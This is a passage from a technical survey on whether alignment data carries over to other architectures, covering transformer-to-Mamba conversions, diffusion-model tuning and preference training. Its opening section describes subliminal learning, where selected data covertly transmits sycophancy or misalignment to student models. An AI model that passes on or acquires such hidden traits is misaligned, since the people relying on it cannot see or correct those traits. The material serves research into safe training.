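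In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) distinguished two senses of "the same model", having the same initial weights and having seen the pretraining data in the same order. They used small Pythia and OLMo transformers that differed in one or both of these, and counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
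|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between Pythia and OLMo was weak, though well above chance. The medians understate the contrast because they exclude the many students that showed no clear effect. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Training students directly on the teacher's probabilities passed traits between models more consistently.

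Hidden traits pass between model families more readily through ordinary language than through numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between families through prose. Preference pairs can also transmit traits between models. Aden-Ali and colleagues devised a method that gives a teacher model a system prompt describing a trait, measures how much the prompt raises the probability of each pair's chosen response relative to the rejected one, and keeps the pairs with the largest increases. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied this method to an older Tülu preference dataset, and the selected pairs made several student models more sycophantic or misaligned.

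*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that more samples from a teacher model can make its hidden traits easier to recover, though transfer between model families is noisier. Public datasets are large enough for this effect to matter.

### Which effects could survive a change of architecture

The explicit content of the examples should transfer best between architectures. A recurrent model trained to imitate thousands of refusals can lower its loss only by making refusals more likely, whatever kind of layers it has. It is less certain how far the model will also refuse in situations the examples don't cover.

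Patterns spread across the text, such as the contrast between two Qwen3 models, should also carry over to a different model to some extent. The Dolci pairs increased agreement with wrong challenges in both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 8B, which is built on Llama. Neither model starts from Qwen3's weights, so the effect does not depend on shared weights. Olmo Hybrid trained on the same pairs and may well have acquired the same fault. Testing its SFT and DPO checkpoints on the 1,000 questions and 11 challenges would settle this. A rise in agreement similar to Olmo 3's would be good evidence that an unintended effect of alignment data can carry over from one architecture to another. A much smaller rise would be harder to interpret, because the hybrid's borrowed learning rate may have been too low.

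The signals in number sequences are the least likely to carry over to a non-transformer model, since they are already weak between two families of transformers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces them to directions in a model's internal activations that are partly specific to that model. Nobody appears to have tested a transformer teacher with a recurrent student. A recurrent model trained from scratch should be fairly well protected from these signals, but a hybrid converted from a transformer keeps many of the original weights and so starts much closer to that transformer.

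## Converting a trained transformer into another architecture

Developers convert a trained transformer by keeping most of its weights, replacing some or all of its attention layers with recurrent ones, and training the result to match the original. The Mamba and RWKV chat models described earlier started instead from their own pretrained checkpoints. Because most of its weights come from a model that is already an assistant, a converted hybrid gets some of its behavior from that model as well as from its training data. Conversion also takes far less compute than pretraining. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) trained each hybrid on about 20 billion tokens in less than five days on eight graphics cards, whereas pretraining a model of this size usually takes trillions of tokens.

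### Turning attention weights into Mamba weights

In each transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Wang and colleagues copied the MLPs unchanged and replaced the attention in some of the layers.

Attention is mathematically closer to recurrence than it looks. Before it adds up the values $v_s$, it applies a function called softmax to the scores $k_s^\top q_t$, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Without softmax, and leaving out a constant, the output is

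$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} (k_s^\top q_t)\, v_s = S_t q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

This is a recurrent layer like Gated DeltaNet, except that it never fades or overwrites what it has stored.

Mamba's $x_t$ corresponds to the value in attention, $B_t$ to the key, and $C_t$, which sets what the layer reads out of its state, to the query. Wang and colleagues therefore initialized the weights for each with the matching attention weights. The only new parameters were those that control how the state fades and how strongly each token updates it.

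The converted layer omits the softmax, so its output differs from the original's. If two earlier tokens have scores of 5 and 1, softmax gives the first one 98% of the weight, while the raw scores give it only 83%. With thousands of tokens in the context, this flatter weighting can leave the most relevant token with little influence. Wang and colleagues gave the Mamba layers a larger state to compensate, but the layers have to learn to use it, so the model needs more training after the weights are copied.

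### Three stages of training

Wang and colleagues converted two chat models, Zephyr-7B-β and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the first stage they took prompts from UltraChat and UltraFeedback and had the original transformer, the teacher, write new responses. They trained the student on each response $\hat{y}$ with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \Big[ -\log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) + 0.1\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \Big]$$

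The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the teacher $\pi_T$ and the student $\pi_\theta$ differ in the probabilities they give to every possible next token, and is zero when those probabilities are identical.

The KL term contains information that the response does not. Suppose that on a borderline request the teacher starts an answer 60% of the time and a refusal 40% of the time, and the sampled response is an answer. The first term alone favors a student that always answers. The KL divergence is 0.31 for a student that starts an answer 90% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time, and it falls to zero only when the student matches the teacher's 60% and 40%.

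During this stage, the team froze the MLPs and trained the Mamba layers. They converted the model gradually, keeping every second attention layer at first and later only every fourth.

The second stage was SFT on three public instruction datasets (OpenHermes 2.5, GenQA and Infinity-Instruct), and the third was DPO. The preference pairs for the models derived from Zephyr came from UltraFeedback. Both stages trained all weights.

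Each hybrid apparently used its own SFT version as the DPO reference model, as in ordinary DPO, although the paper's formula uses the teacher. In the training logs of the public checkpoints, subtracting the logged change from the final log-probability gives the reference model's average for the chosen responses. This is −252 for the hybrid with half its attention layers and −267 for the one with an eighth, whereas a shared teacher would have given both the same value.

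### Chat scores after each stage

Wang and colleagues tested the stages separately on MT-Bench, using Zephyr as the teacher, OpenHermes 2.5 alone for SFT, and UltraFeedback for DPO. The table also includes their final Zephyr hybrids, which they trained on all three instruction datasets.

| Training | Half the attention layers | A quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 5.55 | 5.01 |
| Distillation + SFT | 5.61 | 4.97 |
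| Distillation + DPO | 5.42 | 4.84 |
| Distillation + SFT + DPO | 6.69 | 6.10 |
| Final model (larger SFT mixture, then DPO) | 7.31 | 7.03 |

SFT alone changed the scores by less than 0.1, and DPO alone lowered them slightly, but together they added more than a point. Tunstall and colleagues had also found that DPO needs SFT first, but their pretrained model had no earlier training on chat responses, whereas these hybrids had already been trained on Zephyr's. Wang and colleagues don't explain the result, and they give only one score for each combination, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

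Zephyr scored 7.34, and the final hybrid, which keeps half of Zephyr's attention layers, scores almost as high. The larger SFT mixture probably accounts for much of the last 0.6 points of improvement. The public datasets therefore contributed, even though the hybrid started with Zephyr's weights and had already been trained to imitate its responses.

The hybrids beat their teacher, Zephyr, on AlpacaEval, which would not be expected if they had only inherited its abilities. The gain may come from extra data rather than from conversion, because Zephyr never trained on the hybrids' OpenHermes, GenQA and Infinity-Instruct data. *Thinking Slow, Fast* (2025), which distilled Llama models into hybrids for mathematics, avoided this problem by fine-tuning the teachers on the same data as the students. Wang and colleagues report no such control for Zephyr.

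### Preference accuracy barely changes as attention is removed

The public checkpoints come with preference results on UltraFeedback. The table combines chat scores from Wang and colleagues with figures from Wang's account, JunxiongWang, and from the Hugging Face checkpoints *mamba_0_75_dpo_ep3* and *mamba_0_875_dpo_ep3*. In the checkpoint names, 0_75 and 0_875 mean that 75% and 87.5% of the attention layers were replaced.

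| Attention layers kept | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Preference accuracy | Mean margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (Zephyr) | 7.34 | 13.2 | 0.781 | 3.80 | 0.75 |
| Half | 7.31 | 20.7 | 0.789 | 2.98 | 0.71 |
| A quarter | 7.03 | 17.2 | 0.781 | 2.64 | 0.71 |
| An eighth | 6.40 | 15.3 | 0.785 | 2.42 | 0.69 |

The hybrids' accuracies are all multiples of 1/256. They correspond to 202, 200 and 201 correct pairs out of 256, a difference far too small to mean anything. Over the same range, MT-Bench falls by 0.9 points. A model can thus become a noticeably worse assistant while ranking held-out pairs as well as before. (Hugging Face's *MambaInLlama_0_50*, a conversion of Llama 3, reached 0.854, but its pairs came from three datasets.)

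Chat scores understate the losses on other tasks. For the Mamba hybrids converted from Llama 3, the MT-Bench score fell from 7.35 with half the attention layers kept to 6.46 with an eighth, while accuracy on the school math word problems of GSM8K fell from 67.9% to 26.9%.

### The same data without the transformer's attention weights

Wang and colleagues also started the Mamba layers from random weights instead of the attention weights, keeping the rest of the recipe the same. With half the attention layers kept, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.69 to 1.04, on a scale that starts at 1. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 48.0% to 26.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When the team left out the Mamba layers altogether, the MT-Bench score was 1.01, so the remaining attention layers were not enough on their own.

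The copied MLPs also needed to be frozen at first. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. Zephyr's perplexity was 2.02. The hybrid with half the attention layers reached 2.09 when its MLPs were frozen for a short first stage, but 9.1 when they trained from the start. With frozen MLPs but randomly initialized Mamba layers, perplexity was 7.4.

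These results show that the conversion depends heavily on inherited weights, but not that UltraFeedback or OpenHermes can only work with a transformer's weights. In xiuyul's run, a Mamba model with its own pretraining learned to chat from UltraChat. The randomly initialized layers had no pretraining and sat between layers that needed meaningful input from them, and a few billion tokens of chat were not enough to make up for this.

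### Zebra-Llama, Llamba and other conversions

In *Zebra-Llama*, Yang, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2025) replaced every ordinary attention layer in Llama models with either a Mamba-2 layer or multi-head latent attention, which stores compressed keys and values. To decide where to put each type, they first built one complete model of each and trained its layers to reproduce the outputs of the original attention layers. Starting from the pure Mamba-2 model, they then swapped in one latent-attention layer at a time and measured how much closer the output probabilities moved to the teacher's. They gave priority to the positions with the largest gains, while keeping the latent-attention layers spread out. The whole process used 7 to 11 billion tokens.

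AMD's *Zebra-Llama* uses much the same datasets as *The Mamba in the Llama*. According to its model card, the text for matching the layers and for SFT came from OpenHermes 2.5, GenQA and Infinity-Instruct. SFT here means distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, which supplies the target probabilities for each token. DPO then used UltraFeedback and two other preference datasets, with the distilled student as the reference model.

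The paper reports that the 1-billion-parameter version preserves all of the original's average score on standard benchmarks, but some individual scores fell and others rose. In the version with four attention layers, accuracy fell from 46.1% to 37.9% on MMLU and rose from 38.0% to 42.3% on ARC-Challenge, with most of the ARC-Challenge gain coming during DPO.

Bick, Katsch and colleagues (2025), in *Llamba*, went further and removed all attention from three Llama 3 Instruct models. They trained the converted models on OpenHermes 2.5 dialogues, using a teacher model's next-token probabilities as targets, not just the tokens in the dataset. On eight benchmarks, none of which measures chat quality, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 68.8%, compared with 69.4% for its original, though it trailed by 7 points on MMLU.

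QRWKV6 applies the same idea to Alibaba's Qwen models, replacing their attention with layers based on RWKV-6. More recently, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) addressed the missing softmax directly in *Attention to Mamba*. They trained a small network $\phi$ so that $\phi(q)^\top \phi(k)$ approximates the exponential that softmax applies to each score, then used the result to initialize Mamba. Their attention-free student reached a perplexity of 14.01, against 13.86 for its teacher. This is evidence that a student can inherit language ability, but it doesn't test whether alignment carries over, because the teacher, Pythia-1B, was a pretrained model with no assistant training.

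### Long answers

Matching a teacher on fixed text leaves the student with a weakness that appears only when it generates long text. One odd token changes the recurrent state, which makes further odd tokens more likely, and the student has not been trained to recover. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, found that students distilled on fixed text can fall into repetition or unrelated prose. The best of six earlier methods they compared kept 68% of its teacher's accuracy at retrieving facts from long prompts and averaged only 21.6% on mathematical reasoning.

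The remedy adds a stage in which the student generates its own responses and the teacher scores every token. The loss is the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$, which penalizes the student for generating tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. Response length starts at 512 tokens and doubles whenever progress stalls, up to about 32,000.

They applied this to Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, and replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers in each with Gated DeltaNet. Both students matched their teachers at retrieval. On MATH-500, the students scored 92% and 93.8%, compared with 96.4% and 97% for the teachers.

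Raje and colleagues did this without using SFT or reinforcement learning on the students. They took prompts for the last stage from public datasets such as Dolly-15K and OpenThoughts, but did not train the students to imitate the datasets' responses. The reasoning behavior that MiMo had gained from reinforcement learning passed to the students through its weights and token-by-token scores.

### Refusals have not been tested after conversion

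No one appears to have published a test of whether refusals or other safety behavior survive a conversion. Wang and colleagues measured chat quality, knowledge, reasoning and retrieval. AMD states that its model has not been evaluated for safety in production use and that the model's biases come from the base model and the teacher.

Zephyr would be a poor subject for such a test anyway, because even a perfect copy would inherit few refusals. Its developers found that removing the built-in alignment of its training datasets improved its MT-Bench score, and they warn on Hugging Face that the model is likely to produce problematic text when prompted to. Llama 3 Instruct had safety training, so models converted from it are better candidates.

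In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) studied two pairs of ordinary transformers, each consisting of a safety-trained model and a less cautious counterpart. For each pair, they chose 90 harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model refused, then moved weights from that model to its counterpart. Moving the MLP weights restored 63 refusals in one pair and 42 in the other, while moving the attention weights restored 17 and 5. Conversions copy the MLPs, so these results are mildly encouraging for preserving refusals.

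The attention layers, however, have a different role. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 pretrained transformers with their instruction-tuned versions. They could detect harmful prompts more reliably from the outputs of attention layers, especially early ones, than from those of MLPs. The MLPs contributed more to making a refusal likely. Altering early attention outputs changed the models' tendency to refuse, and restoring the later MLP outputs undid much of that change.

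If this holds for converted models, the copied MLPs can still produce refusals, but the new recurrent layers have to supply the signal that triggers them. Developers train those layers mainly on educational web pages, code, mathematics and ordinary chat. A recurrent layer could match its teacher closely on such text and still fail to produce that signal for a harmful request, particularly one that is disguised or buried in a long prompt. Later SFT and DPO could also weaken any refusal behavior that survives conversion, since they change the MLPs too.

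A useful test would compare Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Llamba-8B on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look dangerous. It would also need the original transformer fine-tuned on the same text as Llamba. If that model also stopped refusing harmful requests, the cause would be the training data rather than the conversion.

### Inherited behavior and learned behavior

Suppose a developer converts a cautious chat model using nothing but cooking recipes, and the result still refuses to explain how to make a bomb. The recipes did not teach it that. Published conversions are less extreme, but they have the same problem as evidence about datasets, because the student receives behavior from several sources at once:

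| Model | Starting weights | Main source of training targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-Chat | Mamba's own pretraining | Responses in UltraChat |
| Zephyr hybrids | Zephyr | Zephyr's responses and probabilities, then public instruction and preference data |
| Zebra-Llama | Llama 3 Instruct models | Probabilities from an 8B teacher, then public preference pairs |
| Llamba | Llama 3 Instruct models | Teachers' probabilities on public text |
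| Raje and colleagues' hybrids | Qwen3-4B, MiMo-7B-RL | Teachers' probabilities, lastly on the students' own text |

Only Mamba-Chat tests whether a public dataset can teach a different architecture to behave like an assistant. In the other rows, a good score could come from the inherited weights, the teacher or the data. The Zephyr hybrids are a particularly weak test because their teacher had already been trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback.

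Conversions show that developers can reuse the trained transformer itself. Meta has not published the data it used to train Llama 3 Instruct as an assistant, so nobody outside the company can repeat that training on a Mamba model. But Bick and colleagues needed only the weights and open text to make a recurrent model with similar benchmark scores. Conversion can also carry over flaws. If a transformer gives in whenever a user objects, the converted model may do the same, even if the conversion data contains no such exchange.

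To test whether a converted model's refusals come from the original transformer or from Tülu 3, researchers could compare it with a Mamba model pretrained from scratch. The two models would be matched in size and general ability, then trained on the same Tülu 3 examples. If both learned to refuse plain harmful requests but only the converted model refused disguised ones, its extra robustness probably came from the transformer rather than Tülu 3.

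## Training diffusion models on the same examples and preferences

Recurrent and hybrid models generate text from left to right, so they can compute the exact probability of any response, as a transformer does. Diffusion language models can't, at least not without a lot of computation. So for diffusion models, the case for reuse needs more support for its second premise, that any model that assigns probabilities to text can train on this data.

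Diffusion language models usually use a transformer, so the network itself is not the obstacle. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model with the same number of layers and width as Llama 3 8B, but without the causal mask that stops each token from attending to later ones. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) kept the configuration of Qwen2.5 7B and started from its weights. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters.

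### Why the probability of a response is hard to compute

A diffusion model can produce a given response in many ways because it may fill in the positions in any order, whereas a left-to-right model can produce it only by writing the tokens in sequence.

Suppose the model fills in the two-token response "Good morning" one position at a time, in random order. With both positions masked, it gives "Good" a probability of 0.5, and once "Good" is filled in, it gives "morning" 0.8. The response therefore has a probability of 0.40 in this order. If the model starts with "morning", it gives that word 0.2 and then "Good" 0.5, for a probability of 0.10. The two results can differ because the network isn't constrained to make them equal. Each order occurs half the time, so the exact probability of the response is their average, 0.25. A response of 100 tokens has about $10^{158}$ possible orders, far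 too many to add up.

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) averages the logarithms of the routes' probabilities instead of the probabilities. Here it is $\frac{1}{2}(\log 0.40 + \log 0.10)$, or −1.61, which corresponds to a probability of 0.20. The exact log-probability is −1.39. The ELBO never exceeds the exact value, and equals it only if every route gives the same probability.

Averages of logarithms are easy to estimate from random samples. The software masks a random number $\ell$ of the response's $L$ tokens, has the network predict them, and computes

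$$\hat{B}(y \mid x) = \frac{L}{\ell} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{masked}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, \tilde{y})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the response $y$, and $\tilde{y}$ is the response with its masks. In the example, one draw gives −2.30 if both tokens are masked, −1.39 if only "Good" is, and −0.45 if only "morning" is. The first outcome happens half the time and the others a quarter of the time each, so the average is −1.61, as it should be. A single draw can be far off, though, and each one costs a full pass through the network. Nie and colleagues needed 128 draws for a stable estimate. A left-to-right model gets the exact number from one pass.

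If a fixed rule decides which position to fill next, each response again has only one route, so its exact probability can be computed as a simple product. *FEROM* (2026), on reinforcement learning for diffusion models, cites *DUEL*, a paper on exact likelihoods for masked diffusion. The training methods below all use the ELBO or something similar.

### Instruction tuning with masks

Instruction tuning needs only a modest change. In LLaDA's version, one training step goes as follows:

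1. The software leaves the prompt intact.
2. It draws a masking rate $\tau$ at random between 0 and 1.
3. It masks each token of the response independently with probability $\tau$.
4. The network reads the prompt and the partly masked response and predicts the original token at every mask.
5. The software adds up the losses at the masks, divides the sum by $\tau$ and adjusts the weights.

As a formula, the loss is

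$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\,\tilde{y}}\left[\frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{masked}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, \tilde{y})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over random masking rates and masks.

Suppose a user asks how to cook an egg and the response is "Boil for eight minutes". At a masking rate of 0.5, the software happens to mask the last two words. The network gives "eight" a probability of 0.1 and "minutes" 0.8, for losses of 2.30 and 0.22. Their sum, divided by 0.5, is 5.05. On another pass, the rate is 0.25 and only "minutes" is masked. With "eight" visible, the network gives "minutes" a probability of 0.95, and the loss is 0.05 divided by 0.25, or about 0.2.

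Dividing by the masking rate keeps low rates from counting too little. At a rate of 0.25, the software masks each token only a quarter of the time, so each masked token has to count four times as much. With this weighting, the average loss is exactly the negative of the ELBO. Diffusion SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the example response, whereas ordinary SFT raises the log-probability itself.

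One random mask per example is enough for this. The loss is proportional to the ELBO estimate, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many training steps. Training is less efficient than for a left-to-right model, because each pass trains on only about half of the response's tokens instead of all of them. Ye and colleagues also propose a different weight, which depends on how much visible text surrounds each masked token.

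A left-to-right model can train on every assistant turn of an UltraChat dialogue in one pass, because it predicts each turn only from the text before it. A diffusion model trained this way could use the user's later replies when predicting an earlier answer. Nie and colleagues therefore treat a dialogue with $n$ turns as $n$ separate examples, each with the earlier turns as its prompt, and pick one at random. This leaves the dataset's text unchanged, but each pass through it trains the model on only one assistant turn per dialogue.

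The loss also trains the model to predict earlier words from later ones, which ordinary SFT never does. LLaDA's pretraining does this too, and the effect is visible in a test on 496 pairs of lines from Chinese poems. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a transformer, gave the next line correctly 75.9% of the time and the preceding line 38.0%, while LLaDA scored 48.8% and 42.4%. LLaDA had learned fewer of the poems, but its accuracy depended much less on direction. The models' training data differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the order of prediction probably affected what each model could do with the poems it had learned.

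### How padding teaches a model to stop

A left-to-right model stops when it writes the end marker, but a diffusion model starts with a fixed number of masked positions, perhaps 512, and has to fill all of them even if the answer is one word.

LLaDA learns where to end a response by predicting padding, which software for transformers leaves out of the loss. Nie and colleagues use end-of-sequence tokens as padding and treat them as part of the response, so the network has to predict them like any other token. When LLaDA answers a question, it fills the unused positions with these tokens and the software deletes them. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 75.3% with 256 positions, 73.8% with 512 and 75.3% with 1,024, so the number of positions made little difference.

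This method makes the model very confident about end-of-sequence tokens, because many training examples are padded with a long run of them. The usual way of generating text keeps the most confident predictions at each step, so it fills the response with end-of-sequence tokens before producing the answer. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for three ways of choosing which predictions to keep.

| Predictions kept at each step | LLaDA before SFT | LLaDA after SFT |
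|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.3 | 72.0 |
| Most confident | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Most confident, in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right | 64.4 | 73.8 |

All the results in the last column come from the same weights. Anyone who tested the tuned model with the setting that worked best before tuning would conclude that the instruction data had ruined it. The remedy is to finish one block before starting the next, which partly restores left-to-right generation.

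### LLaDA and Dream after instruction tuning

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA on 4.5 million instruction pairs. They give the pairs' subjects, such as code, mathematics and instruction following, but not their sources, so LLaDA is weak evidence about public datasets. Ye and colleagues trained Dream-Instruct on 1.8 million pairs from Tülu 3 and the SmolLM2 collection, which was made for a family of small transformers. The table gives the diffusion models' scores next to those of two transformers whose developers used other data and added reinforcement learning.

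| Benchmark | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 59.9 | 62.5 | 49.7 | 74.7 |
| MMLU | 65.5 | 67.0 | 68.4 | 76.6 |
| MATH | 26.6 | 39.2 | 29.6 | 75.5 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 81.0 | 78.3 | 91.6 |
| MBPP | 34.2 | 58.8 | 57.6 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval | 47.6 | 55.5 | 59.8 | 84.8 |

Dream clearly learned to follow instructions from public data written for transformers. It beats Llama 3 by 13 points on IFEval.

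The comparison with Qwen is harder to interpret. Dream started from Qwen's pretrained weights, and before instruction tuning the two scored almost the same on MATH, with 39.6 for Dream and 41.1 for Qwen. Afterward, Qwen was 36 points ahead. Most of that gap probably comes from Alibaba's private data and reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues' fine-tune of Qwen 2.5 7B on the Tülu 3 instruction mixture, which is much closer to Dream's training, scored 49.4 in mathematics. That is about ten points above Dream, though the two teams' data and test settings still differed.

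*LLaDA-MoE* (2025) reports that a diffusion model with 1.4 billion active parameters was comparable to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after instruction tuning. None of these comparisons hold the instruction data fixed. Nie and colleagues trained diffusion and left-to-right models on identical text and found that they performed about equally well across six tasks, but that experiment covered only pretraining.

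### TESS 2, the comparison on the same Tülu data

In *TESS 2*, Tae, Ivison and colleagues (2025) compared a diffusion model with a standard model tuned on the same instruction data, a comparison that LLaDA and Dream lack. They turned Mistral 7B into a diffusion model by training it on about 45 billion tokens of ordinary text, then tuned it on the Tülu 2 data. They also tuned the original Mistral on Tülu 2 in the usual way. A second version used the newer Mistral v0.3 and the Tülu 3 data.

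TESS 2 represents each token as a vector of scores over the vocabulary and adds random noise to the scores instead of masking tokens. The network removes the noise over about 100 steps. The training loss is again cross-entropy on the response tokens, with the prompt left intact.

To control for the extra 45 billion tokens, Tae and colleagues also trained Mistral on the same number of tokens without changing how it generates text, and then tuned it on Tülu 2.

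| Model | Instruction data | AlpacaEval | SQuAD | TriviaQA | IFEval | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1 | Tülu 2 | 77.1 | 86.0 | 50.4 | 36.8 | 43.3 | 52.5 |
| Mistral v0.1 with extra pretraining | Tülu 2 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 20.5 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 40.7 |
| TESS 2 v0.1 | Tülu 2 | 63.1 | 85.4 | 49.3 | 30.5 | 8.4 | 14.5 |
| Mistral v0.3 | Tülu 3 | 63.3 | 48.9 | 36.7 | 62.7 | 38.4 | 54.7 |
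| TESS 2 v0.3 | Tülu 3 | 62.2 | 84.8 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 10.8 | 36.5 |

In the Tülu 2 runs, the diffusion model nearly matched the original Mistral on the question-answering benchmarks SQuAD and TriviaQA. On IFEval, it came within 1.5 points of the control with extra pretraining. It was far behind on BBH and GSM8K, which require multi-step reasoning, and the extra pretraining accounts for only about a third of those two gaps. Tae and colleagues read the outputs and found them coherent but with basic reasoning errors.

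Moving from Tülu 2 to Tülu 3 shows how a change of data affects each kind of model, although the Mistral version changed at the same time. On IFEval, the transformer gained 25.9 points and the diffusion model 24.1, so the improvement in precise instruction following carried over almost in full. On GSM8K, however, the transformer gained 2.2 points and the diffusion model 22.0, and on AlpacaEval the transformer lost 13.8 points and the diffusion model 0.9. The premise that behavior depends mostly on the data therefore holds well for IFEval but poorly for the rest of the table.

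The diffusion model's weakness in mathematics seems to come partly from too little suitable training data. When Tae and colleagues trained both v0.1 models on a large set of worked GSM8K-style problems, the diffusion model scored 66.6 and the transformer 51.2. They suggest adding more mathematics and reasoning to instruction mixtures for diffusion models.

Instruction data alone could not turn the transformer into a diffusion model. Without the 45 billion tokens of conversion training, the v0.1 model scored 0 on AlpacaEval and 1.1 on GSM8K. The choice of transformer also mattered. After a short conversion run, text from Mistral had a perplexity of 24, while text from Llama 3 had a perplexity of 880.

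Dream and TESS 2 are thus conversions, like the hybrids in the previous section, but they are better evidence about datasets. Their developers started from pretrained models rather than finished assistants, so most of the assistant behavior should come from the instruction data.

### Preference training with estimated probabilities

DPO needs four log-probabilities for every preference pair, and a diffusion model can supply only estimates of a lower bound. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, put ELBOs in their place:

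$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma(s), \qquad s = \beta\big[B_\theta(y_c) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_c)\big] - \beta\big[B_\theta(y_r) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_r)\big]$$

$B_\theta$ and $B_{\text{ref}}$ are the ELBOs under the model and its frozen reference, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses. The score $s$ corresponds to the margin in ordinary DPO.

Noise is more harmful here than in instruction tuning because the loss is a curved function of the estimates. Suppose the true score of a pair is 0.7, which gives a loss of 0.40. If the noise adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability, the estimated score is 3.7 or −2.3, with losses of 0.02 and 2.40. The scores still average 0.7, but the losses average 1.21, three times the true value, and repeating the calculation many times does not remove this error.

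The noise also misdirects training. In DPO, the size of a pair's gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-s)$, which is close to zero once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. This factor is 0.05 for a true score of 3, but it averages 0.25 with the same noise of plus or minus 3, so training keeps updating the model on a pair it has already learned.

Zhu and colleagues proved that the bias in the loss is at most the average standard deviation of the estimated score, and that the added variance is at most four times the score's variance. Reducing the noise in the score therefore reduces both errors. They do this in three ways:

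- *More draws.* They estimate each ELBO from eight random masks instead of one.
- *A new masking rate for every draw.* If the software draws $K$ masking rates and $J$ masks at each rate, the variance of the estimate is $V_{\text{rate}}/K + V_{\text{mask}}/(KJ)$, where $V_{\text{rate}}$ comes from the choice of rate and $V_{\text{mask}}$ from the choice of tokens. If both equal 8, eight masks at a single rate give a variance of 9, and one mask at each of eight rates gives 2, for the same amount of computation.
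- *Shared draws.* They use the same rates and masks for the model and its reference.

Using the same random masks for the model and its reference matters most. At the start of training the two are identical, so the true score is zero. If the software masks both words of the "Good morning" example for the model but only "morning" for the reference, the estimates are −2.30 and −0.45, and the response appears to have become much less likely even though the model hasn't changed. With the same mask for both, the difference is exactly zero. As training goes on, the two models still give similar estimates for the same mask, so most of the noise continues to cancel.

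### What the noise reduction achieved

Zhu and colleagues tested each remedy separately. The table shows the variance of the score and four of their nine benchmarks.

| Masking rates | Masks per rate | Shared draws | Score variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No preference training* | | | | 78.6 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
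| 1 | 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

Without shared draws, the standard deviation of the score is about 47, compared with a mean margin of 1.16 for the Mamba model trained on UltraFeedback. Despite this noise, training lowered GSM8K and IFEval by less than a point and produced the best Arena-Hard score in the table.

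This may be partly because $\sigma(-s)$ always lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much even an extreme score can change the weights. Without shared draws, the variance of the loss rose about 20,000-fold, but the variance of the gradient, which determines the changes to the weights, rose only about fourfold. Zhu and colleagues suggest that independent draws may also expose the model to more varied data. Each row is one training run, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Most scores rise together from one draw to eight, which is fairly good evidence that more draws help, but the evidence that shared draws improve the finished model is weak.

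The noise also affects preference accuracy, which the Mamba and Zephyr comparison relied on. If a pair has a true score of 1.16 and the noise is normally distributed, the estimate has the right sign 88% of the time with a variance of 1.0, but only 57% of the time with a variance of 44.0. A diffusion model measured with one draw could therefore appear to have barely learned a preference that it had learned well.

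### A lower bound can mislead

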